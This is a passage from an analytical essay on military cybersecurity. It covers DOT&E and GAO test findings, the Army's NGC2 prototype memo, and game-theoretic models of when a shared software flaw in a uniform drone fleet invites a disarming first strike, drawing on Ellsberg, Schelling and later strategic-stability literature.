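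Security testing can fall behind schedule even in a programme as large as the F-35. Testers planned nine cyber tests for the 2025 fiscal year but carried out three, mainly because the team had lost many of its staff. Competing demands on the programme's budget also limited testing. The three tests found new deficiencies, but they had to use permanently grounded aircraft that the programme needs for developing software, which restricted how disruptive the testers could be. DOT&E wants more robust tests on more representative equipment. Until those are possible, testers will have trouble trying attacks meant to put the aircraft out of action, the kind most relevant to a disarming first strike.

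The Air Force keeps delivering new software in stages to its air operations centres, from which commanders direct air campaigns. In the 2025 fiscal year it did not test the security of the supply chain behind that software, although DOT&E had been recommending such a test in its annual reports since 2022.

Staff shortages could make these problems worse. DOT&E could not observe a cyber assessment of the Pentagon's cloud office software in August 2025 because it had too few people, and it plans to study the effects of recent cuts to the testing workforce. If fewer testers find fewer flaws, a lower count in future reports will not necessarily mean that weapons are safer.

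### The Army's warning about its command system

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed an internal memo about an early version of the Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2. Anduril was then building a prototype with the software firm Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller contractors, and it now leads the system's shared data layer.

In an Army memo, Chiulli found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in the NGC2 prototype, a battlefield communication system (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Chiulli rated the system "very high risk" (Reuters, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, 2025) because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect. Particle.news' digest of the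 coverage, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, adds that any authorised user could see all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several outside companies' applications had severe flaws.

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that its platform had no vulnerabilities. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the memo was part of a process for ranking flaws by urgency and reducing them. According to the Particle.news digest, Garciga said that the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

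Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Army was scanning new software continuously as engineers added it. Every application also had to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before operational use. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing the system, said that taking the finished system apart for security scans "would take forever".

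The Army probably fixed the worst problems, because missing logs and overly broad access are basic faults with well-known remedies. But the evidence for the repairs comes from the Army and its contractors, and DOT&E's annual report, published six months after the memo, has no chapter on the system. The scans and reviews also resemble the lists of controls that officials gave GAO in 2018, when other officials told the auditors that the results of attempted break-ins were a better guide.

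The episode is also a mild real-life version of the alarming memo imagined earlier for the owner in the strait. The Army's memo reached the press within four weeks, so a rival could have learned of the weaknesses almost as soon as the Army's own commanders did. The Army responded with repairs rather than panic, but it was dealing with a prototype in peacetime and had no enemy fleet offshore.

### From one flaw to a whole fleet

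A test team usually attacks one weapon system at a time, and GAO cautions that each of its examples is unique to that weapon. The auditors seldom report whether the same attack would have worked on every aircraft or ship of that type, which would depend on whether all of them had the same software version, settings and passwords. The auditors leave out the weapons' names and many details to protect secrets, so outsiders cannot work out the answer. They also warn that programmes may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

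Secrecy may help flaws spread. The Pentagon usually classifies flaws in weapons already in service as top secret or higher. At the time of the 2018 audit, the officials who assessed weapons across the department could not tell one programme about a specific flaw they had found in another. Experts told GAO that new weapons could contain flawed designs because their designers did not know those designs had caused problems elsewhere. Two drones from different makers could therefore share a weakness that neither maker knows about.

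DOT&E warns that the military's reliance on cloud computing and similar technology has concentrated risks from several missions in the same infrastructure, and that connections between systems make local flaws more dangerous. In long-running exercises, red teams used their access to some commands' networks to prepare attacks in other parts of the world. This supports the idea that a single point of entry can lead to many targets, but the exercises involved the networks of military commands, so applying the result to a fleet of drones is an inference.

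Little public evidence exists about automated forces, partly because testers lack the means to collect it. DOT&E has asked for test ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, and for realistic simulations for assessing autonomous ones. It was still developing methods for testing the security of AI. A lack of published findings about a drone fleet is therefore weak evidence that the fleet is secure.

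It is harder to establish whether a rival could reach a flaw in wartime. In a crisis the owner might change its encryption keys, disconnect some of its networks or move its boats out of range. An attacker who got in beforehand might keep its access, but could not be sure of it. During the 2025 fiscal year DOT&E sponsored nine missions in which teams tested the physical security of military sites, and at several sites they found weaknesses that could let hackers into the networks. An attacker using such a route would probably need someone at the site before the fighting started.

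The rival would also need to know how long the boats would stay idle. In the GAO audit, one test team stopped a weapon only briefly by rebooting it. The operators who needed outside help may have lost theirs for much longer, though the auditors do not give a time. If the owner can restart its boats remotely in ten minutes, the rival's ships may still be in the middle of the strait when the guns come back on. But if a technician has to visit each of the 2,000 boats, the rival may finish crossing before the owner has recovered more than a few.

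## When does a shared flaw make it pay to strike first?

A working exploit gives the rival in the strait a reason to attack only if attacking looks better than leaving the owner alone. That comparison depends on four quantities:

- q, the chance that a strike disarms the owner
- G, the gain to the rival if it does
- L, the loss to the rival if it does not and the owner fights back
- W, the value of waiting, meaning whatever the rival expects to get if it does not attack now

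G, L and W share one scale, and W is negative if the rival expects its position to get worse. A strike brings G with probability q and costs L with probability 1 − q, so on average it is worth qG − (1 − q)L. Striking pays when this is more than W, which works out to:

q > (L + W) / (G + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival gains 10 if its attack succeeds, loses 30 if it fails (L = 30), and gets 0 if it waits. It should then attack only if it is more than 75 percent sure (30/40) of disarming the owner. If L were only 10, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. A low L is plausible with drones, since a failed attempt to switch off unoccupied boats may bring a milder reply than a failed attack on crewed ships.

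Nuclear strategists made similar calculations during the Cold War. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) sets out the American and Soviet options in a small table, with payoffs for striking first, being struck first and no war, and an estimate of how likely the other side was to attack. Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, thought the table was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". The formula here has the same limits, since nobody can measure G or L for a real war, but it shows which changes would push a government towards attacking.

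### One program or three

Suppose the rival's exploit has an 80 percent chance of working. If all 2,000 machines run the same program, the rival has an 80 percent chance of disarming the owner. That is above the 75 percent threshold, and the strike is worth 2 on average.

Now suppose the machines are split evenly between three programs with nothing in common, and the rival has an exploit for each, again with an 80 percent chance of working. All three exploits will work only 51 percent of the time, and the strike is worth about −9.5. The rival would disable 80 percent of the machines on average in both cases, so a planner who looked only at that average would miss that a strike pays only against the uniform force.

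This result assumes that the rival has to disable all three groups. If it could cross the strait with one group still working, it would need only two of its three exploits to succeed, and the chance of that is about 90 percent. The varied force would then be easier to disarm than the uniform one. Splitting the software therefore protects the owner only if each group of 667 machines could stop the crossing by itself.

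### Fear of being attacked

The value of waiting falls if the rival thinks the owner may attack. Suppose the rival puts the chance of an attack at one in four and the value of being attacked at −40. W then drops from 0 to −10, and the threshold drops to 20/40, or 0.5. The rival has a 51 percent chance of disarming the force with three programs, so that force is now just worth attacking, even though its software has not changed.

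Ellsberg calls this threshold the "critical risk", the chance of being attacked at which a state would be indifferent between striking and waiting. With the same illustrative payoffs, it varies as follows.

| Chance that each exploit works | Chance of disarming one program | Critical risk | Chance of disarming three programs | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | None needed | 51% | 24% |
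| 90% | 90% | None needed | 73% | 2% |

"None needed" means that the rival would attack even if it felt perfectly safe. Where the critical risk is 5 percent, a single odd radar contact might be enough to make it attack. Ellsberg likewise argued that if one side's nuclear weapons are very vulnerable, the other could rationally strike on highly ambiguous signs of attack, which any warning system sometimes produces.

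Adding weapons can make this worse. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to station American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would do little to discourage a well-planned Soviet surprise attack, because it would destroy most of them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike more powerful, so Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting. An owner that buys another 2,000 boats with the same flaw may be making the same mistake, at least if the boats can attack as well as defend. The new boats would frighten the rival without making its exploit less likely to work.

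Schelling (1980), in *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, used numbers to illustrate the finding that fear of surprise attack either makes two calculating players attack or changes nothing. In his main example, each player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack together. Each player also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent for each player, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If either player's chance exceeds 50 percent, the other does better by attacking. The first player can foresee that attack, so it attacks too.

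Fear has a similar all-or-nothing effect in the strait. Raising the rival's estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 20 percent does not make the force with three programs worth attacking, but raising it from 23 percent to 25 percent does. A government could watch tension build for weeks without any effect on the rival's decision and wrongly conclude that a little more would be harmless.

Imperfect warning systems can produce a more gradual spiral because each side has to choose how much evidence of an attack it needs before it responds. If one side decides to respond on less evidence, its opponent is in more danger from a false alarm and may do the same. Both would be better off if they agreed to require more evidence, but neither could easily check that the other complied, because the agreement would cover future decisions rather than equipment that can be counted. Checking would probably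 be harder still with automated forces, because the amount of evidence a boat needs before it fires may be a software setting that its owner could change overnight without the rival seeing anything.

Less intuitively, a player can gain from being worse at surprise attack. If a player in Schelling's example had only half the chance of achieving surprise, it could tolerate a 75 percent chance of irrational attack by its opponent before wanting to strike, up from 50 percent. The opponent would know this and have less to fear. Schelling concluded that a state might do well to improve its enemy's warning system at its own expense. An article in War on the Rocks applies the idea to the Cold War, arguing that Soviet vulnerability was also a danger to the United States because it could lead to a war that neither side wanted. By this reasoning, the rival in the strait might be safer if the owner repaired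 its boats, though the rival would have to give up a possible victory.

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) analyse a simple bargaining game and find that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, each side tends to back off as the other gets tougher. Uniform drones could plausibly meet both conditions. Losing them kills no one, which reduces the losses from conflict, and a shared flaw increases the advantage of moving first. The paper also finds that the probability of conflict does not simply fall as the losses from it rise, so making a war in the strait more damaging would not necessarily make it less likely.

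### Exploits that expire

W also depends on whether the exploit will still work later. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the owner will offer a compromise worth 3 next week, and that otherwise the dispute will drag on, which is worth 0. A strike on the uniform force is worth 2. If the exploit will last, the rival can wait for the offer and strike if it does not come. Waiting is then worth half of 3 plus half of 2, or 2.5, so the rival should wait rather than strike now.

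If Friday's update will close the flaw, waiting is worth only 1.5, and the rival does better to strike on Thursday. The owner has created this incentive just by scheduling maintenance, without making a threat or moving any ships.

In this example, striking and waiting are worth nearly the same to the rival. If the compromise were worth 10, the rival would wait whatever happened on Friday. An expiring exploit is therefore most dangerous when the rival can gain little from diplomacy and the two choices already look almost equally good.

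Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, see the same pressure in Canopy Wing, a secret American programme from the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. The plans reportedly included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Soviet forces would eventually have recovered and changed many of the arrangements the plan relied on, so the United States would have had only one chance to use it. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this would have encouraged a massive attack rather than a threat. "Use or lose" normally describes the position of the state whose weapons are in danger, but here it applies to the attacker.

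A government may, however, want to save a good exploit for a more important war. In *A cyber SIOP?*, Long compares planning for cyber operations with the SIOP, the American nuclear war plan. Long sees little technical reason to save an exploit that works only on equipment one country built for itself, but it might be better to keep one that works on a widely used industrial control system. The rival may therefore be more willing to use a flaw in a control program the owner wrote itself than a flaw in a chip that dozens of countries buy, even though the chip flaw would give it access to more machines.

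### Why the rival cannot simply make a threat

Governments often threaten force before using it. The rival could tell the owner about the exploit and demand concessions, but the owner would then look for the flaw and fix it. A vague threat would sound like a bluff, so the rival would have to give details that the owner could use to find and repair the flaw.

Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The owner of the flawed system cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw open after learning of it, so a rival that reveals its advantage loses it. They conclude that exploits are better for "winning" than for "warning". Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but patches for it appeared within weeks of its discovery. By contrast, a state can show its enemies its nuclear missiles without making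 them much less destructive.

The owner does not know how weak it is. It will bargain as though it had 2,000 working boats, refuse concessions it would have made if it had known about the exploit, and perhaps escalate. The rival knows that it can probably win and sees no reason to back down. Both governments may act sensibly on what they know and still end up in a war that full information would have prevented.

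In Gartzke and Lindsay's analysis, the outcome depends on whether the attacker has really got into the system, whether the target notices, and whether the target can fix the problem. Applied to the strait, their results are as follows.

| What the owner finds | If the exploit is not real | If the exploit is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is likeliest |
| An intrusion it cannot fix | The rival can bluff | The rival can extract concessions |
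| An intrusion it believes it has fixed | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

In the middle row, an attacker that reveals its exploit takes a risk because the owner might also rush to use its boats. Any concessions may be short-lived too, since the owner can go back on them once its boats work again. In the bottom row, the repair removes the military advantage, but the owner has learned that its neighbour was preparing to disarm it.

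Gartzke and Lindsay were writing about nuclear forces, and their argument is somewhat weaker for drones. Nuclear powers normally know fairly clearly what the other side could do to them, and a secret intrusion makes that knowledge wrong. Navies already hide a good deal about their conventional weapons, so the two governments in the strait probably disagreed about who would win before anyone found a flaw. But secret knowledge of the flaw could decide a battle, whereas ordinary secrets about range or tactics might shift the odds only a little.

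### Reasons for the rival to hold back

The example favors the attacker by treating 80 percent as a known figure. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a state can test a standard nuclear weapon design on a range, while almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering and a lot of intelligence about its target. If the rival's engineers promise 80 percent but its leaders discount that to 70, the strike is no longer worthwhile. Uniformity weakens this objection because the rival needs to do the custom work only once for all 2,000 boats, and it has one of them in a workshop. Lindsay notes that systems with the same technology throughout are easier to target, although mixed systems are harder to engineer.

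The effect might also wear off too soon. Lindsay observes that a target can often repair the effects of a cyber operation after discovering them. Long doubts that leaders would attack an enemy's nuclear forces by cyber means alone, because they would expect the effect to be temporary and would want to use it to help conventional or nuclear strikes destroy the weapons. In the strait, if the rival's fleet can destroy 50 idle boats an hour, the boats must stay idle for 40 hours for it to destroy all 2,000. If the rival only wants to get its troops across, a few hours may be enough.

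The exploit does not affect any crewed submarines, aircraft or mobile missile launchers the owner has, and a rival that leaves these intact has not disarmed the owner. This is a strong reason to hold back if drones are only a small part of the owner's defences, but a much weaker one if the owner has cut its crewed forces to pay for them. AI may also be making the remaining forces easier to find. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI, together with drones, space sensors and hacked phones, now makes it possible to track and destroy mobile targets such as aircraft carriers, submarines and many missiles, which used to survive by moving or hiding. Bracken adds that no technological advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or counter it. That is somewhat reassuring for the owner, but it also gives a rival another reason to act while it is ahead.

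Finally, the owner can retaliate in other ways even if the strike works perfectly. It might cut off trade, call in allies, attack the rival's power grid or fire missiles at its ports. Such retaliation would reduce G as well as add to L. If it reduced G from 10 to 4, then even with L at 30 the threshold would rise to 30/34, or about 88 percent, and an exploit with an 80 percent chance of working would not be good enough.

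These objections make an attack without a prior crisis look unlikely, because the rival would be giving up a tolerable peace for an exploit that might fail. They carry less weight once the rival believes that war is coming anyway. If it expects a war without the exploit to be worth −20, the threshold falls to 10/40, or 25 percent, and even a rather doubtful exploit looks worth using. Gartzke and Lindsay reach a similar view about cyber operations against nuclear command systems. They argue that fear of escalation tends to restrain these operations in ordinary times, but that they become destabilising when a crisis is already severe.

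### What changes when AI finds the flaws

The analysis so far has assumed that the rival already has an exploit. Finding one used to take scarce experts and a lot of time, but by late 2026 AI had reduced the need for both. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reported that the number of software flaws disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reported that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to allow remote code execution. Such flaws let an outsider run commands on a machine from a distance, which is roughly what the rival needs to do to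 the boats.

Government systems have the same problem. The head of the US military's cyber defences said AI had caused a "tenfold" spike in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's ageing networks, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026). Some of those systems had gone nearly 30 years without a major upgrade, so AI has presumably exposed many existing flaws. In a test with US intelligence agencies, Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to an official cited in Finley's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

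The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account, which he attributed to the head of the National Security Agency, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The difference matters because the rival needs a working exploit, not just a list of bugs, to stop any boats. But AI can help develop exploits too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker the company had identified using an exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit targeted a flaw the software's makers did not yet know about. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thought its own discovery of the flaw might have prevented this.

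The ability is also not confined to one company or country. Finley also describes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

More exploits would make a varied force easier to disarm. Suppose AI gives the rival two independent exploits for each of the owner's three programs, and each exploit has an 80 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works against a given program is 96 percent, and the chance of stopping all three programs is about 88 percent, up from 51 percent with one exploit per program. Variety still helps, but the owner would need more of it, which is expensive.

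The owner can use the same tools, probably with an advantage, because it has the source code and design documents while the rival has one captured boat. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), a Google Cloud executive, expects that developers will eventually build AI into software development and that code will then be harder to exploit than ever. He also warns of a "critical window of risk" before then.

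That window could stay open longer for weapons than for office software, because a patch has to be tested, which could take months for the missile and aircraft programmes in the GAO audit. Rushing a patch is also risky. Hendrix and Faler mention outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and several other organisations, and suggest that hurried patching is breaking things, though nobody has shown this for most of the outages. If the owner in the strait sends a bad patch to 2,000 identical boats, the patch may disable them all.

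A good patch can also help the attacker until every boat has it. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google found an AI framework designed to generate exploits from security patches. A careful owner might update 100 boats first and wait a week to check for problems. If the rival obtains the patch from one of those boats, it could use that week to build an exploit for the other 1,900.

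The effect of all this on the pressure to strike quickly is harder to predict. If the owner finds flaws faster, each exploit has a shorter life, and the rival has more reason to use it at once. A rival that finds flaws faster has less reason to hurry, because it loses little by letting one exploit expire if it expects to find another next month. A large stock of exploits would also ease the commitment problem, because the rival could stop one boat in full view of the owner, give up that exploit, and threaten to use the rest.

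If this reasoning is right, the riskiest time may come when the owner starts to catch up. A rival that used to find new flaws every month but now finds fewer might conclude that its current exploit is the last good one it will have.

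## Why might the owner feel pressed to use its forces before losing them?

The owner in the strait may learn of the flaw while its boats still work. Suppose its engineers report that an outsider could probably stop all 2,000 boats, that the rival may already know how, and that a fix will take time. The government would then have at least seven options.

- Attack at once, while the boats still obey. This might destroy the ships that would carry an invasion, but it starts the war that the boats were supposed to prevent.
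- Raise the alert. Sending more boats to sea with weapons ready makes them harder to surprise but no harder to hack, and the rival may think an attack is coming.
- Predelegate. If local commanders may fire after losing contact with the capital, the rival gains less by cutting the links. But more people can then start a war, and an ordinary radio failure could look like the beginning of one.
- Let the machines act without orders. The boats could fire on any warship that crosses a set line, even with no contact. That also removes the person who might have noticed a mistake. Some players in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues turned to automation.
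- Disconnect and patch. Cutting the data link closes some of the ways in, but not all of them, and the owner can no longer recall the machines, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out about uncrewed craft with nuclear weapons. The force may also be at its weakest during the repair.
- Fall back on people. Crewed ships may not have the flaw, and using them is probably the least provocative way to keep a guard on the strait. But the owner may have few left, and people who rely on automation tend to lose the skills they need to take over from it.
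- Negotiate. Talks could calm the crisis, but an owner that admits to the flaw invites demands, and if it mentions a coming repair, it gives the rival a deadline.

Horowitz and colleagues expect that a nuclear-armed state that fears a disarming attack, even mistakenly, might automate more of its launch process, put its weapons on higher alert, give field commanders more authority or adopt a doctrine of preemption. The owner of a drone fleet might respond in similar ways, though this is an inference from the nuclear case. The owner also has a better alternative than most nuclear powers, since it may be able to fix the vulnerability in days.

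### When losing a weapon is a reason to fire it

The "use it or lose it" argument applies to a weapon only if using it would leave the owner better off than losing it. The owner cannot use the gun posts on its shore early, because they have nothing to shoot at until the rival's ships come within range. The boats and aircraft can reach the rival's fleet, but attacking early with them helps only if they destroy targets whose destruction would make the later loss of the boats and aircraft matter less.

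Even if the owner uses its forces early, they may not work, because good evidence that the rival can stop its boats is also good evidence that the boats may stop halfway through an attack.

Suppose that peace is worth 0 to the owner and that it loses 40 if the rival switches off the boats and crosses. If the owner attacks first, it loses 15 if the boats work and 50 if the boats stop partway, because it has then started a war and has nothing to fight with. Suppose the exploit is certain to work if the rival strikes first. The table compares attacking with waiting. The numbers are invented, like those for the rival.

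| Chance that the boats stop during the owner's attack | Average result of attacking | Attacking beats waiting if the chance of a rival attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −15 | 38% |
| 25% | −24 | 59% |
| 50% | −33 | 81% |
| 75% | −41 | Never |

In the bottom row, the owner does better to wait even if it is sure the rival will attack. The pressure to attack first is therefore strongest when the owner believes its boats are safe today but will be vulnerable tomorrow. That could happen if the rival must first deliver its exploit through Friday's update or bring a transmitter within range. If the exploit is already in every boat and needs only a signal to activate it, attacking early gains the owner very little. An owner with only a vague warning would not know which situation it was in.

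### What has to be true for the pressure to be real

The owner would feel this pressure only if the flaw affected nearly all of the force at once. If it affects only one of five groups, and the other four can hold the strait, the owner can withdraw that group's 400 boats and repair them without hurrying.

The case for attacking first also requires repair to be slow. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will attack at some point in the crisis, and it trusts its boats to work until then. Its expected loss is 20 if it waits and 15 if it attacks, so attacking looks better. But if a repair takes two days, and there is only a 10 percent chance of an attack in those two days, the expected loss from repairing is 4, provided that the repaired boats are safe. Attacking would be better than repairing only if the chance of an attack before the repair was finished were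 above 38 percent. Leaders who compare attacking only with doing nothing will therefore overestimate the case for war. But if the rival sees boats going offline and decides to attack at once, the chance of an attack in those two days could be much higher than 10 percent.

The owner also has to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the rival is ready to attack. The Soviet KGB built a computer program called VRYAN, which compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to warn leaders when they would need to strike preemptively. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to feed it information that matched what the leadership already believed, and its results then reinforced the leaders' fears. In 1983 Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness because it feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack. Even this fear did not lead the Soviet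 Union to strike. A navy that has just read an alarming memo about its boats may also interpret the rival's movements as preparation for an attack.

Finally, the owner feels this pressure only if it has nothing else that would deter the rival or limit the damage. If crewed ships and allies would cut the owner's loss from 40 to 20, the owner should attack only if it thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 75 percent, even if it fully trusts its boats. A nuclear-armed owner has even less reason to start a war over its drones, unless the drones are entangled with its nuclear forces and it mistakes the intrusion for an attack on both.

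A large state with varied forces will probably rarely meet all of these conditions, but a small state that has replaced most of its sailors with one make of boat could meet them much more easily.

### North Korea's law on early use

North Korea has put a policy of early nuclear use into law. Its parliament passed the law unanimously on 8 September 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*. Kim Jong Un keeps sole authority over nuclear weapons, but if a hostile attack endangers his command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

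The law links early use of the weapons to threats against the command system, because a government that waits until its command has failed may be unable to give orders. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* connects the clause to Kim's fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders. When one man has sole authority over every weapon, he is in effect a component they all share, and the law looks like an attempt to make the weapons usable without him.

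A strike launched "automatically" could still be ordered by a person. The analyst Ankit Panda suggested that a senior official might have the authority to order strikes if Kim were dead. A revised constitution, which South Korea's government released in May 2026, says that Kim "may" delegate a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that this clause publicises existing plans rather than changing them. Fox News reported that the constitution now required an automatic strike, but the provision it quoted is nearly identical to the 2022 law. The constitution seems instead to give Kim an option to delegate, which makes the North Korean policy more a form of predelegation than of automation.

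The law is also a threat, and a government may exaggerate its threats. KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022) describes a defensive policy meant to prevent war. Chad O'Carroll, founder of the website NK News, guessed in Inquirer's *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* that the vague wording was meant to give American and South Korean planners "pause for thought". Other analysts in the article warned that delegating authority in a crisis could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation. Both could be right, since a threat can deter attacks most of the time and still lead to such a miscalculation in a crisis.

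38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) takes the policy more literally. It argues that the law lowers the threshold for nuclear use, and notes that North Korea, which has an estimated 60 to 100 weapons, also rehearses tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. These exercises are better evidence of intent than the law's wording, but they do not show that Kim's officers would launch because a communications link had failed.

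A drone owner could copy North Korea's policy and announce that its boats will attack if anyone interferes with their control network. But the owner would have trouble telling interference from an ordinary fault. Under such a rule, the Starlink outage that set the US Navy's boats adrift could have counted as an attack. The threat would also be weaker than North Korea's, because North Korean officers can still fire their missiles if Kim's command system fails, whereas the exploit in the strait stops the weapons themselves.

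### How speed takes away the time to think

Autonomous weapons could add to the pressure by leaving less time to check whether an attack is real. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two swarms of armed drones close together in a severe crisis. A swarm that waits for human permission may lose to one that does not, so each side lets its software evade or counterattack within a fraction of a second. If a program then mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, the swarms could start a war before either government knows about it.

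During the Cold War, people had time to catch errors of this sort. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, but missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, and double checks exposed each false alarm. Altmann and Sauer also point to programs that already react to each other in ways nobody planned. In 2011 the pricing software of two Amazon sellers pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. High-speed trading played an essential part in the 2010 "flash crash". Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading on the New York Stock Exchange during that crash, but no authority could suspend a battle between two navies in the same way.

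These are analogies, and the designers of pricing software don't fear that a mistake will start a war. Altmann and Sauer also accept that the mechanism works only if both sides have such weapons. In the strait, the rival may attack with code alone, and boats that have stopped cannot counterattack. The argument applies better to the hours before the boats stop. If the owner fears losing them, it may set them to fire sooner, on weaker evidence, and any armed drones the rival has nearby may then have to react just as fast.

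Leaders can feel the same pressure. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the argument that AI could make conventional war so fast that governments fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then delegate launch authority in advance, or plan to launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack but before it lands. People under time pressure also tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgments.

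But Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt this. Militaries want weapons that work and dislike giving up control over them. Nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war going badly. Software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, similarly argue that well-implemented AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient. There is too little evidence from real nuclear forces to settle the matter. For the strait, much depends on whether the faster warning comes from a system without the flaw, because a quick report from a compromised boat would only lead the owner to make a mistake sooner.

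### Why frightened states accept riskier machines

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to accept risky automation if it doubts it could retaliate after an attack. Such a country cannot safely wait for better evidence, so it has more reason to prefer a fast system that sometimes raises false alarms. Their example is Chinese officials, who reportedly worried more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, while American officials worried more about false alarms.

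Automation can also relieve the pressure to strike early. The best-known case is Perimeter, a Soviet system sometimes called Dead Hand. In the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collect, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it checked for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period, about 15 minutes to an hour, it passed launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They could then send up rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos. Former officers disagree about how automatic the system was and whether it ever entered service.

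Former officers explained that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not have frightened the United States. If Soviet leaders received an ambiguous warning, they could wait for proof, because retaliation would follow even if they died. The owner in the strait could try something similar by ordering its boats to fire on any ship that crosses a line, whether or not the capital still exists. Its leaders could then wait too, but only if the order ran on equipment that the exploit could not reach. Perimeter protected against the loss of leaders and communication links, but it would not have helped against a flaw that disabled the missiles.

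Interest in such systems extends beyond weak states. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 proposal by two analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. American policy, however, requires human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Coercion is another motive. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Respondents were randomly told that either an automated system or people would carry out the threat. Automation raised the share of the public who believed the threat by more than 13 percentage points, and the share of politicians who supported backing down by 9 points. The politicians did not,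 on average, find the automated threat more believable, so they may have been worried more by uncertainty about whether it would be carried out than by a belief that it would.

Schwartz and Horowitz still think that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, because the system could malfunction or an enemy could hack it. They consider automated conventional drones much less dangerous because the weapons are far less destructive. But the lower stakes also make governments less reluctant to automate them. A government that would never let a computer launch a nuclear missile might well let 2,000 drone boats fire without orders. If the boats share a flaw, it would be giving more authority to machines it has reason to distrust.

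### A regime that needs its machines at home

A government might also use the same machines to guard its borders and control its own people. No source describes a regime that depends wholly on one such force, so what follows is an inference, based partly on Horowitz. Autocrats often distrust their soldiers, who could turn on the regime, and robotic forces would let a few loyal operators do the work of many from a central command post. If the drones at sea and the drones over the capital run the same program, one exploit could expose the regime to an invasion and an uprising at the same time.

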